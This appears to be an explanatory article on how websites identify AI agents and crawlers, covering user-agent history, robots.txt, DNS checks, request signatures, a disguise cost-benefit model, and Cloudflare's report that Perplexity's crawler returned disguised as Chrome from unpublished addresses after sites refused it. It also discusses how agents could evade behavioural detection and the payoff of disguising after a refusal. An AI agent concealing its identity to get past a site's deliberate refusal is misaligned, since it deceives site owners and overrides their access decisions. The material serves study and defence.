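# Why AI agents misidentify themselves online, and how their identity can be verified

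## How a website tells who is visiting

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that takes actions such as browsing or buying towards a goal that a person or company has set. On the web, it does much of what a person does with a browser, such as loading and reading pages, filling in forms and pressing buttons. The agent's operator is the company or person that runs it, and its user is the person it acts for. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop is both its operator and its user.

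Websites admit some automated visitors and block others. Many of these visitors are crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk, for example to build a search index or a training set. A newspaper may admit a search engine's crawler but block an AI company's, and a shop may admit one shopping agent but block another. These rules work only if the site knows which agent is visiting, but visiting software states its own name, and the web has no dependable built-in way to verify it. An operator whose agent is blocked under its own name therefore has a reason to send it under a different one.

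### One request, from agent to server

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight. The agent's browser opens an encrypted connection to the airline's server and sends a request. The request is a few lines of text that name the page to load, followed by labelled lines called header fields. One of these fields holds the user-agent string, which is the visiting software's description of itself. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for web requests, recommends sending this field so that sites can work around the limitations of particular browsers and count which ones people use.

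On 20 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, Google added an entry to its public list of fetchers. The entry covers agents that run on Google's computers and browse for a user. Their desktop user-agent string is that of an ordinary Chrome browser on Linux, with "compatible; Google-Agent" and a link to an explanatory page inserted in the middle. It lists several product names (Mozilla, AppleWebKit, Chrome, Safari), the older of which are left over from browser history. The IETF discourages software makers from using each other's names, but mostly as a matter of etiquette. If a program presents itself as another, the server may assume that its user wants pages made for that other program.

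The server also receives the connection's network address, or IP address. This is harder to fake than a header field, because the server sends the page back to that address. Each network holds particular blocks of addresses, so a site can often tell a data centre from a home broadband line. An agent running on its operator's servers has an address belonging to the operator or its cloud provider, while an agent running in the user's own browser has the user's own IP address. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that many agents of the second kind also send the generic string of Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, so the address and string together do not distinguish them from people.

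A site can also use cookies and logins to recognize a returning browser or an account. A cookie is a short piece of text that a site gives a browser on one visit and the browser returns on the next. After a login, the cookie links the session to an account. The airline then knows which customer's account is in use, but an agent working in that customer's browser sends the same cookies as the customer would.

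A website can also identify visitors by their behaviour, starting with how they open the connection. The visiting program sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. These lists differ between programs, so the list can show that a visitor calling itself Chrome is really something else. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of clue with request timing, header fields and actions on the page. They recorded six AI agents, human visitors and three traditional crawlers on a test site, and a simple classifier told them all apart with 100% accuracy. Google's and Anthropic's agents looked almost identical at the network level but used the mouse and keyboard differently. The method is much weaker early in a visit. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 100%, was only a little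 above 60%.

Wang and colleagues ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a test site with three tasks, including booking a flight, and compared them with 56 students. Three of the agents pasted text into fields instead of typing it. Manus, an agent from Meta, typed with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys. All seven made the pointer jump straight to where they clicked, without moving it across the page. The researchers' classifier reached an F1 score of 99.9% from behaviour alone, but this fell to 63% when they trained it on the other two tasks and tested it on flight booking. Adding browser properties, such as screen size and fonts, raised the score to 97%. Those properties largely reflected the researchers' own test machines, though, so a real airline would probably get a lower score. The behavioural clues may also become less reliable as agents change, since an operator can make its agent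 type more slowly.

### robots.txt

Site owners can state which parts of a site they want automated visitors to access by placing a text file, robots.txt, at the site's top level. Martijn Koster defined this method in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, later made it a formal internet standard. Each group in the file names one or more crawlers, followed by lines that allow or disallow certain paths. A crawler fetches the file and looks for the group under its own name. If there is none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. If two lines conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer matching path.

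OpenAI uses the name GPTBot for the crawler that gathers training material and OAI-SearchBot for the one behind ChatGPT's search results, so a site owner can disallow the first and allow the second.

However, the crawler itself chooses its name, reads the file and decides whether to comply. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and warn that listing a private path in the file reveals the path to everyone.

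It is also unclear how far robots.txt applies to an agent booking a flight. Google says that fetchers acting on a user's request, including Google-Agent, generally ignore the file. OpenAI says that its rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it visits pages for its users. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation included ChatGPT-User among the names that robots.txt governs. Both companies reason that a person asked for the page. This argument has some merit, since a person's browser does not check robots.txt either, but it means that website owners who object to agents cannot use the file to tell them so.

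### Checking a name against an address

A site can check the name a visitor gives against the IP address the request came from. The simplest method is to look up the address in a published list. OpenAI and Google both publish the address ranges that their crawlers use, so a request labeled GPTBot is suspect if it comes from outside OpenAI's ranges.

Lists go stale, which was the objection of Cutts (2006), in *How to verify Googlebot*. Matt Cutts, then a Google engineer, recalled that when Google moved its crawler to new addresses it had trouble alerting site owners who had written the old ones into their software. The post recommended using the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, in two steps:

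1. The site looks up the name registered for the visitor's address, a reverse DNS lookup. For the address 66.249.66.1 the answer is a machine called crawl-66-249-66-1 in Google's googlebot domain.
2. The site looks up that name and confirms that it leads back to 66.249.66.1.

The second step is necessary because whoever controls an address can make its reverse entry point to any name, including one of Google's. But only Google can make a name in the googlebot domain point to an address, so a match between the two lookups shows that Google vouches for the address.

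Google still recommends this procedure, but an address doesn't reliably identify a company. Some addresses on Google's lists are used by websites that rent space on Google's cloud and fetch pages for their own visitors, so a careless check could attribute a customer's request to Google. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the same problem for agent operators. An operator that rents cloud machines publishes addresses that the cloud company has already published as its own, and little links those addresses to the operator using them. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may carry a bad reputation from a previous holder. The operator of an agent on a home connection has no address list to publish.

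*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) roughly estimates how often visitors falsely identify themselves as a known crawler. If at least 90% of a crawler's traffic came from one network, the study treated requests from any other network as probable fakes. By this measure, 33 of 9,103 requests labeled Googlebot were suspect (0.4%), as were 381 of 15,132 labeled Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu (2.5%). The method can overcount fakes, because a company may legitimately use a second network, and undercount them, because it misses impostors on the usual network.

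### Signatures

A public-key signature puts proof of the sender's identity in the request, so the address no longer matters. The operator generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Software computes a signature from the private key and the text of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text. If someone alters the signed text, the check fails, and producing a valid signature without the private key would take an impractical amount of computing. With a password, the agent would have to share a secret with every site it visits, which Meunier and Major consider impractical and insecure.

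Meunier, of the web security company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are drafting Web Bot Auth, a protocol by which an automated client signs its web requests with a key published at a web address. By their account, a valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the message. It does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone has authorized the request. Signatures carry an expiry time because an eavesdropper could copy a signed request and send it again. Adoption is still partial. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* tells sites to keep using IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings, because Google signs only some of its agents' requests.

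### What each check settles

The flight booking shows the difference between identification, authentication and authorization, which are easy to confuse. Identification is a claim about who is visiting, such as a request that arrives under the name Google-Agent. Authentication is checking that the claim is true, for instance with a signature or a pair of DNS lookups. Authorization is permission to do a particular thing, and the booking needs it from both the airline and the user. The airline decides whether agents may buy tickets on its site at all, and the user decides what this agent may buy and for how much. An agent that has proved its name may still have neither permission, while the airline may let anyone search for fares without asking for a name.

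Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware or a trusted third party, about what software or device is in use. It might show the airline that the agent is an unmodified copy of a certain version. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, stress that this guarantees little about the agent's conduct. The same AI model can produce different outputs from the same input, so an agent proven to be running a trusted program can still book the wrong day.

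There is a further ambiguity in asking for "the agent's identity", because the phrase can refer to at least four things.

| Identity of | In the flight booking | Evidence the airline might have |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Google | IP address, DNS lookups, signature |
| The software or model | A version of the agent and the AI model inside it | User-agent string (unchecked), attestation |
| The running instance | The one session handling this ticket | A session identifier from the operator |
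| The user | The traveller | Login, payment details, a record of the user's permission |

Otsuka and colleagues divide the second row further into the trained model and the agent that someone configures from it with instructions and tools. Two quite different agents can contain the same model, and thousands of copies of one agent can run at the same time.

The differences matter when something goes wrong. Say an agent reserves forty seats and pays for none. The fault may lie with a user hoarding tickets, a session stuck in a loop, a bad software update or a negligent operator. If the airline knows only the operator, it can only block all of that operator's customers or none. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer, and suggested that identifying single instances might require cryptographic methods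 like those used in attestation. In legal scholarship, *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses the term "thin" identity for the link between an AI's actions and the humans responsible for it, and argues that this link depends on telling AIs apart. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged such identification schemes too new to know whether they would work at scale.

### Concealment and impersonation

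An agent can misidentify itself in two ways. It can impersonate another agent that sites treat better, as when a scraper calls itself Googlebot, or it can conceal an identity that sites treat badly, usually by appearing to be an ordinary browser.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found signs that concealment is common. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each distinct visitor its own version of the facts, such as a different home town. Two months later, they began asking AI chatbots about these people and companies. The details in an answer revealed which visitor's copy had reached the chatbot. Across 18 chatbots, many answers traced back to visitors with ordinary browser strings, and some chatbots' visitors rotated through several of them. These results are good evidence of the route the text took, but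 weaker evidence of who ran the visiting program, which could belong to an outside supplier. An agent may also use a browser string without intending to hide. Meunier and Major note that an agent built on Chromium may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

A check that stops bots from impersonating others may not stop them from concealing what they are, because it needs a claim to test. The DNS lookups expose a scraper that calls itself Googlebot, but nobody, including Google, can check whether a scraper that calls itself Chrome is telling the truth. No list exists of the addresses from which people use Chrome, and people's browsers do not sign their requests in this way. The airline could refuse every visitor without a signature, but it would then turn away nearly all its human customers. Meunier and Major accept this limit. Clients choose whether to sign, and they designed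 the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

A site can still look for concealed agents by their behaviour, though it may mistake some people for machines. But the tools many sites have may not detect agents this way. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of their seven agents still completed the tasks. Only Manus failed. It is listed in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself.

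## Browser user-agent strings and when a false name pays

Ordinary browsers were sending misleading names long before AI agents existed, and almost all of them still do. Browser makers chose these names because websites sent better pages to some names than to others, and nothing checked whether a name was true. Few of these companies meant any harm, so the history is a fairly clear example of how this incentive alone can lead to misleading names.

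### From Mosaic to Chrome

The first popular graphical browser was Mosaic, from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). WebAIM's *History of the browser user-agent string*, a mock-biblical account that quotes real strings, gives Mosaic's as `NCSA_Mosaic/2.0 (Windows 3.1)`. The string contained the browser's real name, its version number and the operating system.

Netscape's browser came next, with the string `Mozilla/1.0 (Win3.1)`. "Mozilla" was the company's code name for it, short for "Mosaic killer". Netscape could display frames, which divide a window into panes that each load a separate page, but Mosaic could not. Some site owners therefore made two versions of their pages and set their servers to send the version with frames only to browsers whose string contained "Mozilla". Web developers call this browser sniffing.

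Checking the user-agent string for "Mozilla" worked while there were two browsers to tell apart. Then Microsoft released Internet Explorer, which soon supported frames as well, but sites sent it the plainer pages without frames because its string didn't start with "Mozilla". Microsoft changed the string to `Mozilla/1.22 (compatible; MSIE 2.0; Windows 95)`. This put "Mozilla" at the front, where servers checked for it, and the browser's real name, MSIE, in the parentheses, where the standard allows any comment.

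Jamie Zawinski worked at Netscape, whose "Mozilla" name Microsoft had borrowed, but he blamed the site owners. In *user-agent strings*, Zawinski (1998) called them "ill-advised" for guessing a browser's abilities from its name, and wrote that Microsoft had no other way to let its users see many pages in full. The memo proposed a tidier format for future strings but kept "Mozilla" as the first word because existing servers and log-analysis programs relied on it being there.

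Netscape lost most of its users to Internet Explorer, and its successor project, Mozilla, wrote a new engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. This engine was called Gecko, and Firefox later used it. Sites began to look for "Gecko" in the user-agent string and send their more modern pages to browsers that included it. That left out Konqueror, a Linux browser with its own engine, KHTML. Its developers thought KHTML was just as good as Gecko, so they changed Konqueror's string to `Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; Konqueror/3.2; FreeBSD) (KHTML, like Gecko)`.

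Apple adapted KHTML for its own browser, Safari, and at first disguised the browser to keep it secret. According to VentureBeat, all of Apple's network addresses begin with 17, so anyone reading the logs of a website that a tester visited from the Apple campus could have spotted an unknown browser name next to an Apple address. Don Melton, who led the project, made the test versions identify themselves as Internet Explorer for Mac, and later as a Mozilla browser.

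When Apple announced Safari on 7 January 2003, its user-agent string no longer fully disguised the browser. The string began with "Mozilla/5.0" and details of the Mac, and ended with `AppleWebKit/48 (like Gecko) Safari/48`. *Beware of the Leopard* (2003), a blog post from the same day, complained that Safari's engine was not much like Gecko, so any site that tested for Gecko would get the wrong result. The post advised developers to test for the feature they needed instead of the browser's name. Dave Hyatt, a Safari developer, answered the critics a few days later in a post quoted at length in Willison's *Surfin' Safari* (2003). He wrote that Apple had tried other strings, but a significant share of interactive pages malfunctioned unless the browser claimed to be Internet Explorer or Gecko. The team chose Gecko because it wanted sites to group Safari with the browsers that followed web standards.

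Apple made Safari's engine, WebKit, from KHTML. Someone later proposed on WebKit's bug tracker that Safari stop claiming to be anything else. A developer refused, saying that removing "KHTML, like Gecko" would break numerous menus on real sites and that keeping it "isn't optional".

Google built the first version of Chrome on WebKit and wanted the pages that sites were sending to Safari. Its string opened with "Mozilla/5.0" and details of the Windows system, then continued:

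`AppleWebKit/525.13 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/0.2.149.27 Safari/525.13`

The IETF's advice against using other products' names dates from about this time, and its drafters did not expect much from it. Barth (2010), a Chromium developer, predicted in an exchange about the draft that many browser makers would ignore the advice. Several colleagues badly wanted to clean up Chrome's string, but Chrome needed the word "Safari" in it to work properly on the web. Mark Nottingham, who had posted the draft wording, joked that the standard should require every string to start with "Mozilla/4.0". He agreed that the advice was probably the weakest part of the draft, which was one reason the wording only "encouraged" good behaviour.

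### Browsers that dropped their own names

Up to this point, each company had borrowed another browser's name but kept its own somewhere in the string, so a site owner could still identify Internet Explorer by searching for "MSIE". This changed when some companies found that including their browser's own name put it at a disadvantage.

Opera, a Norwegian browser, resisted using a false name for longer than most and tried to identify itself as just "Opera". Vivaldi's *Client hints or client lies?*, whose author had worked at Opera, describes one result. A large website checked whether each new visitor accepted cookies by sending one and looking for it on the next page. But its Microsoft server software sent cookies only to browsers on a list of those that could handle them, and Opera was not on the list. When the next page loaded without a cookie, the site told the user to turn cookies on.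 Opera eventually had to send Microsoft a fix for the server software.

Some sites' scripts read only one digit of a browser's version number, so they identified Opera 10 as Opera 1. Opera therefore released version 10 with 9.80 in its user-agent string (Willison, 2009).

In July 2013 Opera replaced its own engine with Chromium's, and from that version on its string no longer contained the word "Opera". Opera told site owners to look for "OPR/" instead, at the end of a string that otherwise resembled Chrome's. On Windows the last three tokens were:

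`Chrome/28.0.1500.52 Safari/537.36 OPR/15.0.1147.100`

Opera misspelled its name deliberately, because many sites had special code for the old Opera that would have caused problems for the new one, which worked like Chrome. Some software took years to adapt. WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, checked for "Chrome" before it checked for Opera, and so identified Opera as Chrome. The developer peterwilsoncc (2023) corrected the order in *Changeset 56224*, ten years after Opera's change.

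Microsoft had the same difficulty with Internet Explorer. By 2015 sites had years of workarounds for it, and they still sent these to newer versions that no longer needed them. Microsoft gave its next browser, Edge, a new name and a string almost identical to Chrome's, although Edge ran on Microsoft's own engine. *A brief history of the User-Agent string* explains this as an attempt to get the same pages as Chrome and Safari. When Microsoft later rebuilt Edge on Chromium, sites had workarounds for the old Edge too, so the company shortened the name in the string to "Edg".

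Vivaldi, a small browser from Norway also built on Chromium, went furthest in hiding its name. Until 2019 its string was Chrome's with `Vivaldi/2.9.1705.41` or similar at the end. Vivaldi's *User Agent Changes* lists the problems this caused on some well-known sites. WhatsApp's web version would not open and recommended a competitor's browser. Microsoft Teams did not work. Google Docs displayed a warning, and Netflix suggested that users install Silverlight, an obsolete Microsoft plug-in.

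Vivaldi competes with some of these companies and had a motive to portray them as hostile, but it also tested its claim. Its staff changed one letter of the name, to "Vivaldo" for example, and left everything else the same. The problem went away on affected sites, so those sites were reacting to the exact word "Vivaldi" and not to anything the browser did. Readers could run the reverse test by giving Chrome the Vivaldi string. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone meant to shut Vivaldi out, since an old, forgotten workaround would produce the same results.

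At first Vivaldi kept a list of troublesome sites and sent them a different string. It could not find them all, and on 19 December 2019 it released a version that gave the browser's real name only to Vivaldi's own sites and four search engines known to handle it properly (Vivaldi, 2019). Every other site would be told that the browser was Google Chrome. *Vivaldi opens up an exciting new front in the browser wars* (The Register, 2019) called this a disguise. The company openly accepted that the browser would disappear from popularity rankings as a result.

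Using a false name also hurts other small browsers. If a browser's users are all counted as Chrome users, site owners have less reason to test their pages in other browsers, and the next browser to use its real name is more likely to have problems.

### One string, token by token

The strings that browsers send still contain all of this history. The table breaks down one from an early Chromium version of Edge, token by token, in the order the browser sent them.

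| Token | What it refers to | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla/5.0 | Netscape's code name, with a version that Netscape never released | Sites in the 1990s sent frames only to "Mozilla" |
| Windows NT 10.0 | Windows 10 | A true description of the system |
| Win64; x64 | 64-bit Windows on a 64-bit processor | Helps a site offer the right download |
| AppleWebKit/537.36 | Apple's engine, an ancestor of Chromium's | Sites tested for it to recognise Safari |
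| KHTML, like Gecko | Konqueror's engine, and a comparison with Mozilla's | Sites sent better pages to "Gecko" |
| Chrome/75.0.3763.0 | Google's browser, which shares its code base with Edge | Sites send Chrome their current pages |
| Safari/537.36 | Apple's browser | Chrome needed Safari's pages in 2008 |
| Edg/75.0.131.0 | The browser itself, minus a letter | Avoids old workarounds for "Edge" |

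Someone who knows the history can still work out that this is Edge. *A brief history of the User-Agent string*, written by the developer of a program that identifies browsers from these strings, describes the false tokens more as a way around crude sniffing than as an attempt to deceive anyone who looks carefully. A Vivaldi string from after 2019 can't be identified in the same way, because it has no final token naming the browser.

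The false parts are hard to remove once sites depend on them. Firefox's string includes a build date for Gecko, which for years has been 1 January 2010. Mozilla stopped updating the date because developers were using it to work around bugs in particular versions, and the workarounds caused trouble after Mozilla had fixed the bugs. For a while, test versions of Firefox carried a version number instead of the date. *Notable moments in Firefox desktop pre-release UA string history* (2018) records that Mozilla had to undo this because it broke too many sites, "mostly banks". Chrome on a Mac still reports macOS 10.15.7 because some sites refused visitors with macOS 11. Until 2011, Chrome's string also contained the letter U, which stood for strong encryption that US law had once restricted for export. The Chromium Blog (2011) announced the letter's removal long after the restriction had ended.

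### Client Hints and the meaningless brand

Google began shortening Chrome's string in 2022, mainly for privacy. The full string included the exact browser version, the operating system and, on Android, the phone model. A site can combine these details into a fingerprint, which lets it recognise a device without a cookie. Chrome for Developers' *Prepare for Chrome's user‑agent reduction* calls the default sharing of this information a major factor in tracking people across sites.

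Google's Privacy Sandbox project announced in January 2020 that Chrome would reduce the detail in its user-agent string (Privacy Sandbox, 2022). In April 2022, Chrome 101 began showing only the major version number followed by zeros, in the form 93.0.0.0 instead of 93.0.4577.82. Chrome began replacing the desktop operating system with one fixed value per platform in October 2022, and did the same on Android from February 2023. Chromium's *User-Agent Reduction* gives the example of a Samsung SM-A205U running Android 9, which Chrome now reports as "Android 10; K", as it does every other Android phone. These values are often false, but they make users harder to single out and give no browser an advantage over another.

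A site that needs the details can ask for them through a newer system, User-Agent Client Hints:

1. With every request, the browser sends its brand and main version, its platform, and whether it is on a mobile device.
2. The server's reply may list further details that it would like, such as the exact version of the operating system.
3. The browser includes these in its next request, or declines. It may also send an empty or invented value.

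Chrome 93 sent its brand in this form, according to Chrome for Developers' *Improving user privacy and developer experience with User-Agent Client Hints*:

`"Chromium";v="93", "Google Chrome";v="93", " Not;A Brand";v="99"`

The last entry is an invented brand. WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints*, a community group specification rather than an official web standard, says browsers have had "real incentives" to lie about their brand, both to receive the right pages and to keep sites from blocking their users. It tells browser makers to add at least one invented brand and to change the order of the list over time. MDN's *Sec-CH-UA header* says the purpose is to stop servers from rejecting unknown browsers outright. A site that turned away every unfamiliar brand would also turn away Chrome, and its owner would quickly notice. The idea comes from network protocols, where engineers call it GREASE.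 Software regularly sends harmless nonsense so that other software has to be built to ignore what it doesn't recognise.

The list also lets a browser claim compatibility honestly, which the old string never allowed. Vivaldi can truthfully send the brand "Chromium", which is enough for a site that only needs to know the engine. If browsers in the 1990s could have declared "supports frames" in a separate field, Microsoft would have had much less reason to write "Mozilla".

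The nonsense brand has helped less than its designers hoped. Vivaldi's *Client hints or client lies?* reports two failures. One site crashed when the invented brand came first in the list and contained a semicolon. Chrome and Edge never produced that combination, so the site's developers had not come across it. Vivaldi had to keep its list in a fixed order, which defeats part of the purpose. The other site, in Japan, refused to show its content unless the brand was "Google Chrome" or "Microsoft Edge", and tested separately for Firefox. Invented brands cannot prevent this, because a site with a list of approved names can ignore all others. Vivaldi's author concluded that only the major vendors can tell the truth. Two cases are weak evidence for so broad a claim, though they fit the earlier pattern. Support is also incomplete. *Migrate to User-Agent Client Hints* (web.dev, 2021) lists Chrome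 and Edge as supporting the system and Firefox as not supporting it.

The shorter string can make bots harder to detect, because more people send exactly the same string and a bot that copies it blends in with all of them. WICG concedes that this is partly true but does not consider it a reason to make ordinary people more identifiable.

### The arithmetic of a disguise

The choice that Microsoft, Opera and Vivaldi faced can be written as a short inequality, and the same inequality applies to the operator of an AI agent. Five quantities matter:

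- V is the value of getting access to the site.
- b is the chance that the site blocks a visitor that gives its honest name.
- d is the chance that the site detects a disguise.
- P is the penalty for a detected disguise, such as a lawsuit or a wider ban.
- c is the cost of the disguise, which the operator pays whether or not it works.

An honest visitor gets in with probability 1 − b, so honesty is worth (1 − b)V on average. A disguised visitor gets in with probability 1 − d. With probability d the site catches it, and the operator then gets no access and pays P. The disguise is therefore worth (1 − d)V − dP − c, and it pays when

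(1 − d)V − dP − c > (1 − b)V.

Subtracting V from both sides and changing the signs gives bV > dV + dP + c. Dividing by V gives

b > d(1 + P/V) + c/V.

If the chance of being blocked under an honest name is higher than the threshold on the right-hand side, a false name is the better choice.

Suppose access is worth 10, the penalty is 20, the site detects one disguise in five, and the disguise costs 0.5. The disguise is then worth 8 − 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 on average, regardless of the share of honest visitors the site blocks. Using the real name is worth 5 if the site blocks half of honest visitors, but only 2 if it blocks 80% of them. The operator does better with the disguise when that share is above 0.2 × (1 + 20/10) + 0.5/10 = 0.65, and better with the real name when it is below.

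For browsers, d and P were close to zero, because most sites did not look for disguised browsers and nobody punished Microsoft for writing "Mozilla". The inequality then reduces to b > c/V, which gives a threshold of 0.05 with the same V and c. The actual c was much smaller, since a browser only had to add a word to a string, so even a small chance of receiving a worse page was enough to justify a false name. Vivaldi did give up its place in the popularity rankings, but judged that the pages were worth more.

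A larger V lowers the threshold, because a fixed penalty matters less when there is more to gain. If access is worth 100 instead of 10 and nothing else changes, the threshold drops from 0.65 to 0.245. A fine that deters someone from scraping a recipe site may do little to deter them from scraping a large shop's site.

The inequality also assumes that the operator chooses once, without knowing whether the site will block the agent. An operator can often do better by trying the honest name first and using the disguise only after a refusal. At that point b is effectively 1, so the disguise is worth using whenever the threshold is below 1. With the numbers above and b at 0.5, this strategy is worth 5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 6.75, more than either honesty or disguise alone. To make the second attempt unprofitable, the site would have to raise d from 0.2 to about 0.32, or P from 20 to 37.5. The second attempt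 is easier to catch, however, because an unknown "Chrome" appears from the same address moments after the site refused the agent, whereas a disguise used from the start has no earlier refusal to link it to.

Sending the true name first works only if the operator can tell when a site has refused it. Vivaldi often couldn't tell, because many sites let the browser in but sent it a faulty page, and users blamed Vivaldi. This was a large part of why Vivaldi made a false name the default.

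### Plausible values for AI agents

For AI agents, nobody has measured all five quantities together, but some studies give an idea of b and d. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively blocked AI crawlers. With b that low, most operators would lose by disguising their agents on every site. However, the figure may well be out of date, and an average is a poor guide to any particular site. If a shop blocks an agent by name, b is 1 for that agent at that shop, even if few other sites block it.

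Wang and colleagues' test of Cloudflare's free controls shows how large the gap between b and d can be. The controls blocked requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers because they carried the declared names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User. The two companies' agents that ran in a browser on the researchers' own machines sent generic browser strings, and they were able to complete their tasks. However, the researchers found no sign that current agents actively try to evade detection.

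A more thorough disguise would take more work than borrowing a string. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, where a Mac user would press Cmd+V. Skyvern, an open-source agent, reported a New York time zone and a screen size that did not match the test computer. A site that looks for such contradictions raises d, and the agent's operator can respond by removing them, which raises c. Wang and colleagues expect this kind of arms race. When their detector combined browser properties with behaviour, it needed about a minute of activity to reach its best results, and a scraper fetching a single page may finish before then.

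Operators can also get a site's text from search engine results, an option the inequality leaves out. Seiden and colleagues found that many AI chatbots seem to do this without ever visiting the original site. A chatbot may therefore still use a site's text in its answers when the site blocks its crawler by name, without anyone having used a false name there.

### What each remedy could change

The remedies that companies and researchers have proposed act on different terms.

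| Remedy | Effect on the terms |
|---|---|
| Signed requests | Raise d for impersonation, since an impostor lacks the key. May lower b if sites admit agents whose names they can verify |
| Lists of approved agents | Lower b for agents on the list and may raise it for the rest. Expulsion from the list adds to P |
| Records of a user's permission | May lower b where the site wants to know who is responsible. Raise P if the site can hold that person to account |
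| Anonymous credentials | May lower b, because the site can limit use without asking for a name. Losing the credential adds to P |
| Attestation | Raises d and c if the site demands proof of an unmodified browser |
| Detection by behaviour | Raises d at first, then c as agents adapt |
| Lawsuits and legislation | Raise P |

None of them lowers b automatically. A signature can reassure a site that blocked an agent only because it could not tell the real one from impostors. But if the site objects to the agent itself, the signature makes the block more accurate, and the operator has as much reason to hide as before. Signed requests also barely change d for an agent that poses as Chrome.

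Raising d with a stricter test catches more disguised agents, but it usually also flags more humans with unusual browsers or habits. Attestation could be even harsher on these people if sites required it of everyone. Vivaldi's users might be locked out again, and changing the browser's user-agent string would not restore their access.

### Where agents differ from browsers

Browser makers used false names to get pages that worked. The site owner normally wanted the visitor to read the page, and the block was a mistake or out of date, so the false name did the owner little harm and often some good. An AI agent's operator may be trying to get past a deliberate refusal. The owner may object to the load on the server, to a reader who never sees the advertisements, or to a competitor collecting prices. Such objections give sites a reason to spend money on detection and to go to court, so d and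 P are unlikely to stay as close to zero as they were for browsers.

The remedy for user-agent sniffing also applies only partly to agents. *Beware of the Leopard* recommended testing for a feature instead of a name. A site can test whether a browser supports frames, but no technical test can establish whether a shop wants an agent as a customer. The nearest equivalent is a rule about conduct, such as a limit on requests per minute. Because the rule applies to everyone, it gives nobody a reason to change names. It suits site owners worried about load, but not those who object to agents as such.

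Still, some agents have much the same motive as the early browsers, since a Chromium string makes pages display properly, as Meunier and Major noted. Safety is another reason to use one. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site could recognise an AI agent and show it a poisoned page that human visitors never see. For that agent, being recognised is worse than being blocked, because it could lose more than V, so even a careful operator with nothing to hide might prefer to look like Chrome. But changing the string would not be enough, because the paper points out that agents are more uniform than people and often leave traces of the automation software or browser extension that controls them. A hostile site could therefore identify them whatever name they gave.

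## Perplexity's undeclared crawler

Perplexity runs a chatbot that answers questions from web pages and links to them. Its software visits websites under two declared names. PerplexityBot collects pages for a search index, and Perplexity-User fetches a page when a user's question requires it. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare published *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. They accused Perplexity of first visiting sites under a declared name and, when a site refused it, returning disguised as an ordinary browser.

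### Cloudflare's experiment

The investigation started with complaints from Cloudflare's customers. They had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and had also set firewall rules, which don't depend on a crawler's cooperation, to block both of its declared names. Cloudflare confirmed that the rules worked on the pages in question, but the customers said Perplexity was still getting their content. That alone proved little, because a chatbot can also get a site's text from a search engine or from another site that copied it.

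The researchers designed a test to rule this out:

1. They bought several new domains. No search engine had indexed them, and nothing public led to them.
2. They gave each one a robots.txt file that disallowed every bot from every page, and firewall rules that blocked PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.
3. They asked Perplexity questions about the domains and recorded who visited.

Perplexity described the contents of the sites in detail. The logs showed its declared crawler and, after the firewall blocked that one, a second crawler disguised as Chrome on a Mac. The second crawler used addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched between addresses and networks. When Cloudflare blocked it too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other websites. This is probably the most useful observation in the post, because it links the disguised crawler to the answers.

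Cloudflare then fingerprinted the disguised visitor using network signals and machine learning, and looked for matches across all the sites it protects. It reported matches on tens of thousands of domains, with 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared visitor for user questions. If both figures are right, 11% to 23% of the combined requests were disguised.

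The researchers ran the same test with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer user questions, stopped when it found that robots.txt disallowed it. It stopped again when the researchers removed the disallow line and served a block page instead. No other visitor came afterward in either case. Perplexity faced both barriers at once, so the results do not establish which one prompted the disguise. The post also omits the number of domains and questions tested.

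Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared crawler's fingerprint to the rule that its customers, including those on free plans, use to block AI crawlers. At the time, Cloudflare let verified bots through by default, so the removal also made requests in which Perplexity identified itself more likely to fail. That gives an operator more reason to hide, unless better detection outweighs it. Cloudflare said that its paid bot detection had already recognised all the disguised traffic it observed, but it was unlikely to have observed disguised traffic that it couldn't recognise.

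### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity responded quickly in a post called *Agents or Bots? Making Sense of AI on the Open Web*. It mainly argued that fetching a page for a user is not crawling. A crawler collects pages in advance, it said, whereas Perplexity's agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" (quoted by Contrary Research, an investor's research site). The agents then use the page immediately to answer that person.

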